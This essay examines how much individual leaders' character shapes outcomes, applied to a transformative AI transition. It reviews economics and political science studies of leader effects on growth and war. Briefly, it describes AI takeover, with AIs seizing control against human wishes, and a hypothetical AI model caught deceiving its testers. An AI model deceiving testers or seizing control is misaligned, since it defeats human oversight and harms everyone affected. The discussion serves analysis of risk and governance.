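# How much the character of individual decision-makers shapes a transformative AI transition

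## What does it mean for a person's character to shape the outcome?

A few heads of government and chief executives make many of the large decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as how fast to build it and when to release it. Some of these decisions could easily have gone another way. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Another chief executive with the same staff and computers might have started on time. How much the course of AI depends on such differences between people is a new version of an old question, and historians, economists, psychologists and political scientists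 have each studied part of it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Even if this is true, it may not matter which individuals make those choices. If everyone with a realistic chance of running Anthropic would have made the same choices, it would make no difference which of them ran the company, however much the choices affected the outcome.

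### What is at stake

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has used the term since 2016, says that most people who encounter this definition imagine far too small a change. It charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them much more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change on that scale, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists narrower economic yardsticks for advanced AI, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. The loose definition is enough for a question about leaders, which requires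 only that the stakes be very large.

AI takeover means that AI systems seize control of the future against human wishes. Holden Karnofsky's *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on Cold Takes, describes this as a world in which AIs, rather than humans, determine what happens, whether the AIs kill people or merely contain them. Human takeover means that one person or a small group uses AI to seize control over everyone else. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by Forethought, compares the two dangers, and its argument depends partly on how widely people differ in their morals.

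Obedient AI reliably does what its controller intends, whatever the controller's values. It would not seize power for itself, which removes the danger of AI takeover, but it would serve a would-be dictator as reliably as it would serve a hospital. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one group's rule or values, that becomes nearly impossible to reverse. Political regimes have so far been temporary, partly because rulers age and die. Karnofsky illustrates how that could change with a community of digital people, which are computer simulations of persons and need not age. Whoever set up their virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever the wrong party came to power. Karnofsky finds this disturbing but adds that the same technique could permanently protect human rights.

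### Compared with whom?

A leader effect is the difference between the outcome with this person in office and the outcome with the person who would otherwise have held it. Comparing a leader with no leader at all nearly always exaggerates the leader's importance. With no president, for example, nobody would sign the laws, so every president looks indispensable. The political scientist Gautam Mukunda defines a leader's impact by comparison with the most likely alternative leader, and Big Think's *Measuring Lincoln* explains the idea through baseball. A star's worth to the New York Yankees is the number of extra games the team wins with the star instead of the star's replacement. Jack Welch was by most accounts a very successful chief executive of General Electric, but the company was also good at picking managers. The runner-up would probably have done well too, so Welch's leader effect may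 have been modest.

Nobody can observe how someone else would have acted in the same office at the same moment, which is the main difficulty in judging how much a leader's character matters. One approach is to imagine the alternative systematically. In The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?*, Joseph Nye recalls taking the turning points in America's rise to world leadership and asking what the president's most plausible rival would have done at each. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, the economists Jones and Olken (2005) instead studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on economic conditions.

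The answer also depends on when we imagine the swap taking place. A founder who leaves after ten years hands the company to a colleague, quite possibly one the founder hired. If the founder had never started the company, there would be no successor, so we would have to compare the actual world with one in which other firms employed its engineers. The same person's effect can be small in the first comparison and huge in the second.

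### Three conditions

For a person to matter in this sense, three things have to hold at once: discretion, difference from the replacement, and consequences that last.

An office-holder's discretion is the range of choices they can make that no one else can block. A president has more discretion when vetoing a bill than when trying to get one through a hostile legislature. Pressure can also narrow that range in practice, even when no one holds a veto. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A chief executive under such pressure may still be free to slow down, but many would be unwilling to accept the consequences.

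A decision-maker differs from their replacement if the person who would otherwise have held the position would have chosen differently. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). If the breach really forced the pause, most people in Altman's position would have ordered it, so the pause is weak evidence of anything particular to Altman.

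A decision has lasting consequences if the world is still different after everyone else has reacted to it. Even a bold decision that is entirely the leader's own can have no lasting consequences. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this effect. The estimate does not cover better security or a good example to rivals, which could last longer.

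Suppose a chief executive holds back a finished model for a year because testers have caught it deceiving them, and the runner-up for the job would have released it. During that year the engineers find and fix the fault, and no rival has anything comparable to sell. The leader effect is large. It disappears if the board overrules the chief executive and releases the model, since the outcome is then the same as it would have been under the runner-up. It also disappears if the runner-up is equally cautious, since the model waits a year whoever is in charge. If instead a competitor releases a model with the same fault a week later, the chief executive was still free to act and did act differently from the runner-up, but after a few months the delay has made almost no difference to anyone outside the company.

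Jones and Olken put much of this into algebra. They write a country's economic growth in a given year as

growth = ν + θl + ε

where ν is what is normal for that country, l is the quality of its leader, θ is how strongly that quality moves growth, and ε is chance. Take a leader's death, and compare average growth in the T years before it with average growth in the T years after. The change will vary from one death to the next, and its variance (the usual measure of spread) is

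2σ²/T + 2θ²s²(1 − ρ)

The term 2σ²/T is noise, where σ² is the variance of the chance fluctuations. The rest comes from the leaders, where s² is the variance in quality among them and ρ is the correlation between a leader's quality and the successor's. The leaders' part disappears if leaders cannot affect growth (θ = 0) or if, however powerful the office, successors are exact copies of their predecessors (ρ = 1). A study of this kind that finds no effect therefore doesn't show that leaders are powerless, because they may simply be alike. Short-lived effects are also hard to detect, since a few good months barely change an average taken over several years.

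In the 2011 doctoral thesis *The paths of glory*, Mukunda argues that a leader's effect depends on how much discretion they have and how much they differ from the other people who could have held the job. Parties, companies and armies usually filter candidates for years before one reaches the top, which leaves a pool of people so similar that it hardly matters who wins. Sometimes an outsider gets around the filter. If the constraints on the office are also weak, that person can have a very large effect, for good or ill. In the Big Think interview *Can Leaders Be Measured Like Baseball Players?*, Mukunda says that a company usually does about as well when its second-in-command replaces its head, and that leaders matter either hardly at all or enormously.

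The historical cases in the thesis fit the pattern. Thomas Jefferson, whom Mukunda classes as filtered, handled the Louisiana Purchase much as the alternative presidents would have done, while Abraham Lincoln, who was unfiltered, made radically different decisions from those his alternatives would have made. Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Germany was close to what other potential prime ministers wanted, and where he disagreed with them, British policy followed their preferences. Winston Churchill's unusual preferences, by contrast, did determine policy. These comparisons depend on the historian's judgment of what other leaders would have done. Mukunda also examined eight leaders from dictatorships, armies, business and science and found all eight unfiltered, but this is weaker support than it looks because they were already famous for having mattered. A fair test would also count the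 outsiders who reached the top and changed little.

### Character, and what else differs between leaders

Character means the lasting dispositions that shape a person's decisions. Three of them bear most directly on high office. Judgment is forming accurate beliefs and choosing well under uncertainty. Stability is keeping one's reasoning and self-control steady under stress and over time. Integrity is being honest and keeping to commitments and limits even when breaking them would be to one's advantage. Psychologists also study dark traits, such as narcissism and psychopathy, which tend to undermine these qualities.

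Leaders also differ in ability, ideology and values. Ability includes technical knowledge, quickness and skill in running an organisation, and a person can have it without judgment. An executive may understand every detail of a training run and still believe a forecast because it suits the company's plans. Ideology is a set of beliefs about how society should work, and two ministers of equal honesty and steadiness can disagree about whether the state should own the AI companies. Values are what a person ultimately wants and whose interests they count, and someone could keep every promise while caring only about one nation or one family. These categories overlap, since judgment surely depends partly on intelligence and cruelty is hard to classify as only character or only values, but treating them as the same leads to bad inferences.

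A leader effect includes the effects of character and of other differences between leaders. When growth picks up after a ruler dies, the reason may be that the successor has better judgment, or belongs to a faction with different ideas about inflation. Evidence that leaders matter therefore doesn't establish that character does. Character might account for most of the effect or very little of it, and only studies that measure character separately can narrow this down.

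### The old dispute

The nineteenth-century historian Thomas Carlyle held that the acts of a few exceptional individuals largely determine the course of history. The view survives among military historians. As Jones and Olken recount, John Keegan thought that the lives of just six leaders contain the political history of the last century. His six were Churchill, Roosevelt, Hitler, Mao, Lenin and Stalin. Leo Tolstoy took the opposite view, that so-called historic figures are labels people attach afterwards to events no individual can influence. Karl Marx thought leaders had a little more influence than that. In his view they choose among options that history has fixed for them, and they have much less freedom than they think.

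Many political scientists have been closer to Marx than to Carlyle on how much individuals shape history. Byman and Pollack disagree with them, but report two reasons for their view. The first is that competition between states, domestic politics and institutions outweigh the influence of individuals. The second is that individuals vary too much to support general laws. But that reason is about how hard leaders are to study, so it isn't evidence that they have little influence.

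The German sociologist Max Weber thought that a charismatic individual could matter a great deal where neither a bureaucracy nor traditional norms stood in the way. Tolstoy denies that leaders have discretion, Carlyle assumes they do, and Weber thinks it varies from place to place. Discretion can also change over time under the same constitution. Greenstein observes in *Presidents, Their Styles and Their Leadership* that the American system gives unusual scope to the president's personal qualities, but that Congress typically led policymaking until the 1930s.

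Weber's position is testable, though it can sound like a truism. When the historian Ian Kershaw concluded in *Personality and Power* that democracy limits the individual leader most, the reviewer in the Washington Independent Review of Books thought the point too obvious to need stating. But measurement might have shown that constraints on leaders exist mainly on paper, and Jones and Olken place their own results nearest to Weber's view. Mukunda's filter adds a comparison with the runner-up, which Weber's account lacks. Weak institutions give a leader room to act, but who is in power makes no difference if the runner-up would have used that room in the same way.

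### Two questions about AI

A person's character could matter to a transformative AI transition in two ways. It could affect the chance of avoiding disaster, above all AI takeover, and it could affect how good the future is if AI takeover is avoided. Karnofsky makes a similar distinction when he names the two broad ideas to be most confident in, which are that it is bad if AI systems defeat humanity and good if good decision-makers make the key decisions. Human takeover falls under the second way, because humans would still control AI, though only very few of them.

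Avoiding disaster depends on many companies and several governments, and people disagree about how much any one of them can do. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that this would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, no company leader's caution can be enough by itself, and the character of the few people able to negotiate such an agreement matters more. If a slowdown within one country would be enough, the people running the leading companies have more influence over the outcome.

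The quality of the future after the transition could depend on far fewer people, particularly if obedient AI does whatever its controller wants and lock-in makes the result permanent. Values matter more here, because excellent judgment only makes a person with cruel aims more effective at cruelty. Karnofsky hopes that advanced technology may make good lives so cheap to provide that a ruler could grant everyone freedom and wealth while giving up little, but fears that the person in charge might be "crazy or horrible" and refuse. He also admits that good decision-makers are hard to test for, and suggests trusting those who are willing to hurt their own chances of leading the race in order to reduce the risk for everyone.

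The evidence for the two questions is very unequal. On avoiding disaster, researchers can study rulers who died unexpectedly, wars, near misses and companies that changed chief executives, although none of these cases involved transformative AI. Nobody has yet held power over the whole world with machines that obey every order, so the nearest evidence comes from absolute rulers, all of whom depended on other people to carry out their commands.

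## Do rulers change how well their countries do?

China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong, counting from when the data begin, and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. The leaders who followed, above all Deng Xiaoping, who moved the country towards markets, may well deserve credit for the difference, but comparing average growth under different leaders can't establish that, even with hundreds of leaders.

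One reason is that growth affects who stays in office. Voters tend to re-elect incumbents during booms, and coups are rarer when the economy is doing well. A leader with no influence on growth would therefore last longer if the economy happened to grow, and long-serving leaders would look like good managers. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that a country is about half a percentage point more likely to change its leader in a year when growth is one percentage point lower.

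The other reason is that luck looks like skill. Booms and slumps often last several years, so some leaders serve during a good stretch and others during a bad one, whatever they do. Berry and Fowler (2021) showed this in *Leadership or luck?* using the mayors of large American cities. They shuffled the mayors' terms at random, so that each mayor got credit for years that mostly belonged to someone else. Even after they removed lasting differences between cities, these false terms seemed to explain 34% of the variation in employment growth.

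### Rulers who died in office

Jones and Olken avoided the first problem by studying leaders who died in office. They listed 1,108 national leaders who held power in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office other than in a coup. They excluded the 28 assassinations, since a killing may be a response to trouble already affecting the economy. That left 77 deaths from illness or accident, and they could measure economic growth before and after 57 of them. The leaders who died were about eight years older than the typical leader in power, but otherwise similar.

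For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and after, leaving out the year of the death. Losing a good leader should lower growth and losing a bad one should raise it, so they expected no change on average, and the average change was almost exactly zero. So they tested whether the changes, up or down, were larger than usual.

If leaders make no difference, the change across a death is pure noise, with a variance of 2σ²/T. Here σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the chance fluctuations in annual growth, and T is the number of years in each average. Jones and Olken squared each observed change, divided it by 2σ²/T for that country and averaged the results over all the deaths. They call this average J. It should be close to 1 if leaders don't matter. If leaders do matter, differences between them add 2θ²s²(1 − ρ) to the variance,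 and dividing the new total by 2σ²/T gives an expected value of

J = 1 + Tθ²s²(1 − ρ)/σ²

As before, θ is how strongly a leader's quality affects growth, s is the standard deviation of quality among leaders, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of successive leaders. Nobody can observe quality directly, so Jones and Olken set s to 1. θ is then the increase in annual growth, in percentage points, when quality rises by one standard deviation. They also set ρ to 0, as if each new leader were a random draw. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, which seems likely, the true θ is larger.

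As an invented example, suppose T is 5 years, σ is 5 percentage points, s is 1, ρ is 0, and J is 1.45. Then 1.45 = 1 + 5θ²/25, so θ² is 2.25 and θ is 1.5. Replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation better would raise annual growth by 1.5 percentage points.

The real figures were close to these. J was 1.312, growth had a standard deviation of about 6 points, and θ came out at 1.47 points a year. Over ten years that would make an economy about 16% larger, which is a very big effect for one person.

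The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a J this high would still occur about 6% of the time. Jones and Olken also ran a second test, which assumes less about how growth behaves, by ranking the change in growth at each death against other changes in the same country's history. If leaders didn't matter, ranks this extreme would occur less than 2% of the time. Both results were stronger among the 47 leaders who had been in office for at least two years. When Jones and Olken dated each death five or six years too early, the effect disappeared, as it should. But when they skipped the first two years after each death, the ranking test was no longer significant.

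Skipping those years matters because a sudden death could disrupt the economy whoever takes over. Berry and Fowler cite Timothy Besley and co-authors, who found that annual growth is on average 0.2 points lower in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. If leaders were good or bad at random, the average change should be zero. Some of the apparent leader effect may therefore be disruption from the handover, although 0.2 points is small next to 1.47.

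The effect came almost entirely from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.621, which implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. For the 22 leaders of democracies, J was 1.000, the value expected by chance. Among the autocrats, growth changed a great deal when the leader had ruled without political parties and not detectably when parties existed, though these groups contain only 9 and 15 leaders. Jones and Olken found a similar contrast between autocrats with and without a legislature. We should expect this pattern if leaders need discretion to affect growth.

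Formal power alone isn't enough for a ruler to change how a country does, however. In the poorest third of countries, leaders' deaths had no detectable effect on growth, even when the leader was an autocrat. Jones and Olken suggest that weak or failed states may limit what a leader can do. Even an autocrat has little influence if nobody carries out his orders.

They also looked for the policies through which leaders affect growth. Inflation changed more than usual after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did, which points to monetary policy. They found no convincing evidence of changes in government spending or trade policy, although they had tariff data for only 16 of the 57 deaths.

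### Shuffling the leaders

Deaths in office are rare, and for mayors or company heads it can be hard to find out who died of what. Berry and Fowler devised a test that uses every leader and every year:

1. Measure how much of the variation in an outcome disappears once each leader has their own average. Statisticians call this share r².
2. Shuffle the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping the length of every term the same.
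3. Calculate r² again using the shuffled terms.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often a shuffled history gives a higher r² than the real one.

Luck and long booms raise r² as much in the shuffled histories as in the actual one, so only real differences between leaders should make r² higher in the actual history.

In an invented example, leader A governs for two years, when the economy grows by 5% and 4%, and leader B governs for a third year, when it doesn't grow. Average growth is 3%, and the squared distances from it add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. Under the real order, A's average is 4.5%, each of A's years is half a point from that average, and B's single year equals B's average. The remaining squared distances add up to 0.5, so r² is 1 − 0.5/14, or 0.96. The only other order puts B in the first year and A in the last two, when growth was 4% and 0%. A's average is then 2%, the remaining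 squared distances add up to 8, and r² falls to 0.43. The real order fits much better, as it would if A were the better leader.

With one country and two possible orders, the real order would give the higher r² half the time by chance, so the result means nothing until we add many more leaders. The terms must also differ in length. If A and B had each served two years, swapping them would have left r² unchanged.

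The test produces too many false positives if people sack leaders after bad results the leaders didn't cause. Berry and Fowler simulated this using the turnover they observed in each setting. For national leaders, the false positive rate was 5.5% instead of the intended 5%, so the problem is minor.

The test covered national leaders from 1876 to 2010 and used growth in total output. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffled histories showed a stronger leader effect than the real one. There were signs of leader effects in countries that had always been autocracies and in those that had changed between autocracy and democracy, although the evidence was borderline for the permanent autocracies. There were no such signs in the 35 countries that had always been democracies.

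Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for 24% of the variation in growth within countries. They multiply this by the standard deviation of growth, 6.0 points, and conclude that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points a year, nearly the same as Jones and Olken's figure. But if the 24% is a share of the variance, as an r² is, they should have taken its square root before multiplying, which would give about 2.9 points. The two studies agree that leaders matter and roughly where they matter, but the similar effect sizes may be a coincidence.

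The results for other kinds of leader were very uneven.

| Leaders | Clear evidence of an effect on | No clear evidence of an effect on |
|---|---|---|
| US state governors | State revenue, federal aid, property crime | Income, employment, total spending, violent crime |
| Mayors of large US cities | Nothing tested | Income, employment, public jobs and pay, crime |
| Heads of large US companies | Cash holdings | Eight other measures, including return on assets |
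| Coaches of US sports teams | Winning, in all six competitions studied | Runs scored in baseball, points scored in professional football |

Governors changed how much money a state raised but not how much its residents earned, and differences between the two parties didn't explain this. It makes sense that a leader has more influence on a budget than on an economy, which depends on millions of other people. Economic growth is therefore a demanding test of a leader's influence. A person could have a large effect on a decision they make themselves, such as whether to release an AI system, without visibly affecting growth.

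Berry and Fowler find almost no effect for company heads. With nine outcomes, at least one would pass the usual significance threshold by luck more than a third of the time, if the outcomes were independent. Other researchers have reported larger effects, using methods that Berry and Fowler consider prone to false positives. Coaches are at the other extreme, accounting for 20% to 30% of the variation in their teams' wins. They have a single clear goal and direct control over a small group.

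The negative results may partly reflect the kind of filtering Mukunda describes, since careful hiring and competition for votes both make candidates more alike. Replacing a company's head with a random member of the public could still be disastrous.

### Telling good rulers from lucky ones

Even if leaders matter, it is very hard to tell from their records which ones are good. Berry and Fowler checked how soon any professional American football coach's record became too good to attribute to luck. Four seasons were not enough for any coach in the league's history, and Paul Brown was the first to reach that point, after five. A single four-year presidential term provides even less evidence, because economic growth depends on much more than the president.

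Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. They borrowed their method from research on schoolteachers, where the problem is to separate a teacher's skill from the luck of one year's test scores. They first removed the growth shared across the leader's region each year, then adjusted for growth under the country's other leaders. Finally, they shrank what remained towards zero, because much of any unusual record is luck.

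Of 646 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete growth data, 602 were statistically indistinguishable from average. In simulations where each leader's true contribution was known, judging leaders by average growth in office alone, the figure politicians and journalists usually quote, gave a typical error of 3.2 points a year. Assuming that every leader was exactly average gave an error of 1.5 points, and the best available method reduced this only to 1.3.

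This can look like a contradiction of Jones and Olken, but the two findings are compatible. Easterly and Pennings accept that leaders differ, and estimate the standard deviation of their contributions at 1.33 points, close to the earlier figure. The difficulty is in knowing who is who. Go back to the invented example, where one standard deviation of quality was worth 1.5 points a year and the noise in annual growth was 5 points. If we ignore lasting differences between countries, the share of a leader's record that we should believe after T years is

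θ²/(θ² + σ²/T)

With five years in office this is 2.25/(2.25 + 5), or 31%. Suppose growth under one leader is 4 points above normal for all five years. The best estimate of that leader's contribution is 1.2 points, with a 95% range of −1.2 to 3.7. We can't rule out that the leader made no difference or did slight harm, even though we assumed that leaders matter. Jones and Olken could detect an effect because they pooled 57 deaths, which averages out most of the noise.

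The 44 leaders who did stand out are an odd group. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, ranks first, and the list of successes also includes Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore. Deng isn't on the list, partly because growth in China is volatile and partly because it was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon count as significantly bad for growth, in part because the method compares the United States with Europe, which was growing fast at the time. I doubt many economists would accept that verdict on Eisenhower. Easterly and Pennings admit that different growth data often produce a different list, and that their method understates the effect of leaders who changed their countries permanently.

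Autocrats don't stand out either. Leaders of established democracies made up 27% of the sample but 36% of those with a significant effect. Easterly and Pennings estimate that the quality of leaders varies more in autocracies (a standard deviation of 1.35 points, against 1.04 in democracies), but the difference is within the margin of error. Growth is also almost twice as noisy in autocracies, which makes the rulers' contribution harder to detect.

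The studies disagree about democracies, where neither Jones and Olken nor Berry and Fowler found an effect. I give more weight to these two negative results. Easterly and Pennings infer leader quality from the fact that years under the same leader resemble each other more than years under different leaders. But years under the same leader are also closer together in time, so a four-year boom with other causes can be mistaken for the effect of a good leader. Berry and Fowler guard against this mistake by shuffling whole terms of office. However, Jones and Olken's study includes only 22 deaths of leaders in democracies, too few to rule out a modest effect there.

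A few years of good results are weak evidence that a leader has good judgment. Voters choosing a leader and boards judging a chief executive therefore need another kind of evidence.

### Do autocrats ever help?

Some people defend autocracy on the grounds that a ruler without constraints could do more good. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined growth in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They called an autocrat growth-positive if average growth under that ruler was significantly higher than the average for all countries and years, and growth-negative if it was significantly lower. Chance alone should put 2.5% of autocrats in each group. In their main estimate, 3.3% were growth-positive, which is not significantly more than chance would produce, and 6.8% were growth-negative, which is significantly more.

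They also compared growth before and after these rulers took power. Growth fell under the growth-negative autocrats but did not rise under the growth-positive ones, so even the apparent successes may have inherited a boom.

The finding that autocrats rarely help growth is open to doubt. Easterly and Pennings showed that most rulers' records are too noisy to stand out, so many autocrats who did help would go unnoticed. The excess of bad autocrats may also come partly from comparing them with the whole world, which makes any ruler of a country that has grown slowly for a century look bad. Easterly and Pennings instead compared leaders with others in the same country and region. In their results, 15 leaders from outside the established democracies were significantly good for growth and 13 were significantly bad.

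So it is unclear whether autocrats help or harm growth on average, compared with others who might have ruled the same country. But none of this evidence supports giving a ruler more power in the hope of getting a good one. Outcomes would be more extreme, and nobody could reliably tell in advance whether the ruler would be good or bad.

### Kings, cousins and parliaments

The studies so far infer a leader's quality from growth. A better test would measure quality separately and look at leaders whose quality was determined by chance. Ottinger and Voigtländer realised in *History's Masters* that Europe's royal families came close to meeting both conditions. Kings usually inherited the throne whether or not they were fit for it, and many were the children of close relatives. Inbreeding raises the risk of genetic disorders and lowers cognitive ability on average, but the royal families didn't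 know this.

Carlos II of Spain, who came to the throne in 1665, was an extreme case of inbreeding. His parents were uncle and niece, and their ancestors had married relatives for generations. He began to talk at four and to walk at eight, and Spain declined badly during his reign. Carlos III, who became king in 1759, had parents who were only distantly related, and historians regard his reign as one of the most successful of the time.

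The study's accepted manuscript covers 339 monarchs in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800, with data on inbreeding for 238 of them. Ottinger and Voigtländer took their ratings of rulers from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1913 graded each monarch's mental ability as high, low or neither. Woods also graded how each state had fared, including its finances, trade, law and order, and standing abroad. Because one man's opinion is a doubtful measure of a state's success, Ottinger and Voigtländer also measured the change in a state's territory during the reign and the change in the urban population within its borders.

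They measured inbreeding by the chance that a person's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. That chance is 6.25% for the children of first cousins and 25% for the children of siblings, and it was slightly over 25% for Carlos II.

Monarchs whose inbreeding was one standard deviation higher were 0.31 standard deviations less able, and their states performed 0.25 standard deviations worse. Their states also lost about 5% of their territory and 4% of their urban population, relative to what happened under less inbred rulers. If inbreeding harmed states only by making rulers less able, we can estimate the effect of ability by dividing the harm by the loss of ability. Since 0.25/0.31 is about 0.8, a ruler one standard deviation more able improved the state's performance by about 0.8 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 16% more territory and 14%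 more urban population. In the six states with annual estimates of output, such a ruler raised annual growth in output per person by an estimated 0.2 percentage points. This is far less than the modern figure, but about equal to average growth in those centuries.

A weak state might have caused its ruler's inbreeding. A king in trouble may have married a cousin to secure an alliance, leaving an inbred heir to rule a state that was already weak. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' generation, which was about half the total for Carlos II. The results hardly changed. A state's earlier performance also didn't predict how able its next ruler would be.

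They then compared monarchs who faced strong constraints, usually from a parliament, with those who didn't. Among unconstrained rulers, one standard deviation more ability added about 14% to a country's territory and 16% to its urban population. Among constrained rulers, ability had no detectable effect. The same pattern appears within England. Before 1600, the ability of its monarchs mattered about as much as in France and Spain, but the relationship disappeared afterwards as parliament gained power.

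This finding agrees with the modern evidence on autocrats, but it is the less well supported half of the study. Inbreeding doesn't predict ability strongly enough to give a precise estimate of the difference between constrained and unconstrained rulers. When inbreeding alone is compared with how states performed, leaving out ability, constrained states did slightly better under more inbred kings. A real effect of that kind is implausible, so the estimate for constrained rulers is probably noisy. Strong parliaments also arose mainly in north-western Europe, where much else was changing, and those other changes could explain part of the difference. Even so, three studies of different centuries, using different methods, all found that leaders matter less where others can block them, and I think that is the firmest conclusion in this field.

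### Is it ability or character?

Woods graded both the rulers and their states himself, so he may have judged kings clever because their kingdoms did well. That could create a strong relationship between ability and success even if ability had no effect. He also believed that superior families bred superior rulers, but this bias should have worked against the finding by leading him to rate inbred monarchs too highly. Ottinger and Voigtländer regraded the rulers themselves and got similar results. Their best reply to the concern about biased grades is that the relationship between inbreeding and lost territory doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the ruler. We can be fairly confident that inbred monarchs were bad for their states, and somewhat less confident that low ability was the reason.

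Inbreeding could also have harmed states by affecting rulers' height, strength, lifespan or number of children, but the authors tested these and none explained the result. More inbred rulers did tend to have lower non-cognitive ability, which includes emotional stability. In an exploratory analysis, mental ability accounted for about three-quarters of the effect on states and non-cognitive ability for much less. But the ratings of both are rough, and rough ratings make a trait seem to explain less than it does. This may affect non-cognitive ability more, because a king's temper is probably harder to judge from the archives than his intelligence.

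Woods intended to leave moral qualities out of the grades for ability, but the notes behind the grades suggest that this was difficult. Woods described Carlos III as just and sincere, and wrote that he was "Not brilliant, but had a very well-balanced mind". This describes judgment, stability and integrity more than intelligence. The more able monarchs also fought fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles, which could reflect good judgment about when to fight. The effect of ability may therefore include some of the effect of character, but nobody can say how much.

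The studies of modern leaders also don't measure character. Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that when a leader leaves unexpectedly, growth falls if the replacement is less educated and rises if the replacement is more educated. Education is easy to record, but it is a poor guide to whether a person keeps promises or stays calm under pressure.

Jones and Olken's growth figures can't separate character from policy either. After Samora Machel, the president of Mozambique, died in a plane crash in 1986, average annual growth rose from −7.7% to 2.4%. Machel had nationalised all private land and set up a one-party communist state. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, turned to free markets and made peace with the rebels. The rise in growth could reflect these changes in policy, a difference in the two men's judgment, or both.

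## Do leaders decide whether countries go to war?

An attack on another country, unlike economic growth, can follow from one person's order, so if leaders matter at all, we would expect to see their influence in war. But countries don't get their leaders at random. A country that expects a war may choose a leader who readily favours military force, and the war might then have come whoever was in charge. *Leaders and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a similar argument about Hitler by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who thought that war reparations and the Great Depression had made room in Germany for a militarist regime, and that plenty of other people could have led it.

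The best answer to this objection is to find cases in which chance decided who held power.

### When assassins miss

The study of leaders' deaths and growth excluded assassinations. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) compares successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. A country's troubles may explain why someone attacks its leader, but whether the leader dies often depends on something trivial. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes before a bomb went off near the speaker's platform. If he had spoken a little longer, the bomb might have killed him, even though Germany's circumstances before the explosion would have been the same.

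Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than in the year after a failed attempt, and these moves tended to last. The effects on war were more mixed. Assassinations tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was weaker evidence that they could end large wars sooner. Conflict did not clearly change after leaders died of natural causes in office, although economic growth did.

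A threatening situation can't easily explain these results, because both groups of countries had faced an attack on their leader. But the success of an attack isn't pure luck, since conspirators inside the palace guard are probably more likely both to kill the ruler and to have a new government ready. The attack itself could also provoke reactions that widen the gap between the two groups, whatever the ruler's personal qualities. A dead ruler's supporters may take revenge, and a ruler who survives may use the attempt as an excuse for a crackdown.

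### Elections that could have gone either way

Very close elections choose leaders almost at random. If a candidate wins by a handful of votes, different weather on polling day might have reversed the result, so countries where candidate A narrowly won should closely resemble countries where A narrowly lost. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

In *Leader age and international conflict*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024) studied close elections between candidates of very different ages. Countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate had narrowly won. The difference was larger in presidential democracies where the president's party also controlled the legislature, and in more firmly established democracies. As with economic growth, leaders seem to matter more when they have more discretion. But they affect conflict even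 in democracies, where the studies of growth mostly found that leaders had no effect.

The simple correlation between age and conflict runs the other way. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes. The relationship reversed only in personal dictatorships. One possible explanation is that wary voters turn to older candidates when conflict looks likely. Older leaders would then preside over more conflicts even if they made conflict less likely. Selection may not fully explain the difference between the two studies, because the one based on close elections covers only democracies. Still, the contrast is a reason for caution about other correlations between leaders' traits and conflict,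 which selection could also distort.

Even a perfect lottery between candidates doesn't reveal which of their characteristics made the difference. Bertoli and Hazlett (2025), in *Seeing Like a District*, set out exactly what a close election can measure. In the case of age it is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | m = 0]

where Y(1) is the amount of conflict a country would have if the older candidate won, Y(0) is the amount if the younger one won, m is the margin of victory, and E means the average across countries. This is the effect of electing the older candidate. The effect of age itself would require comparing one politician at 70 with the same politician at 45, and no election does that.

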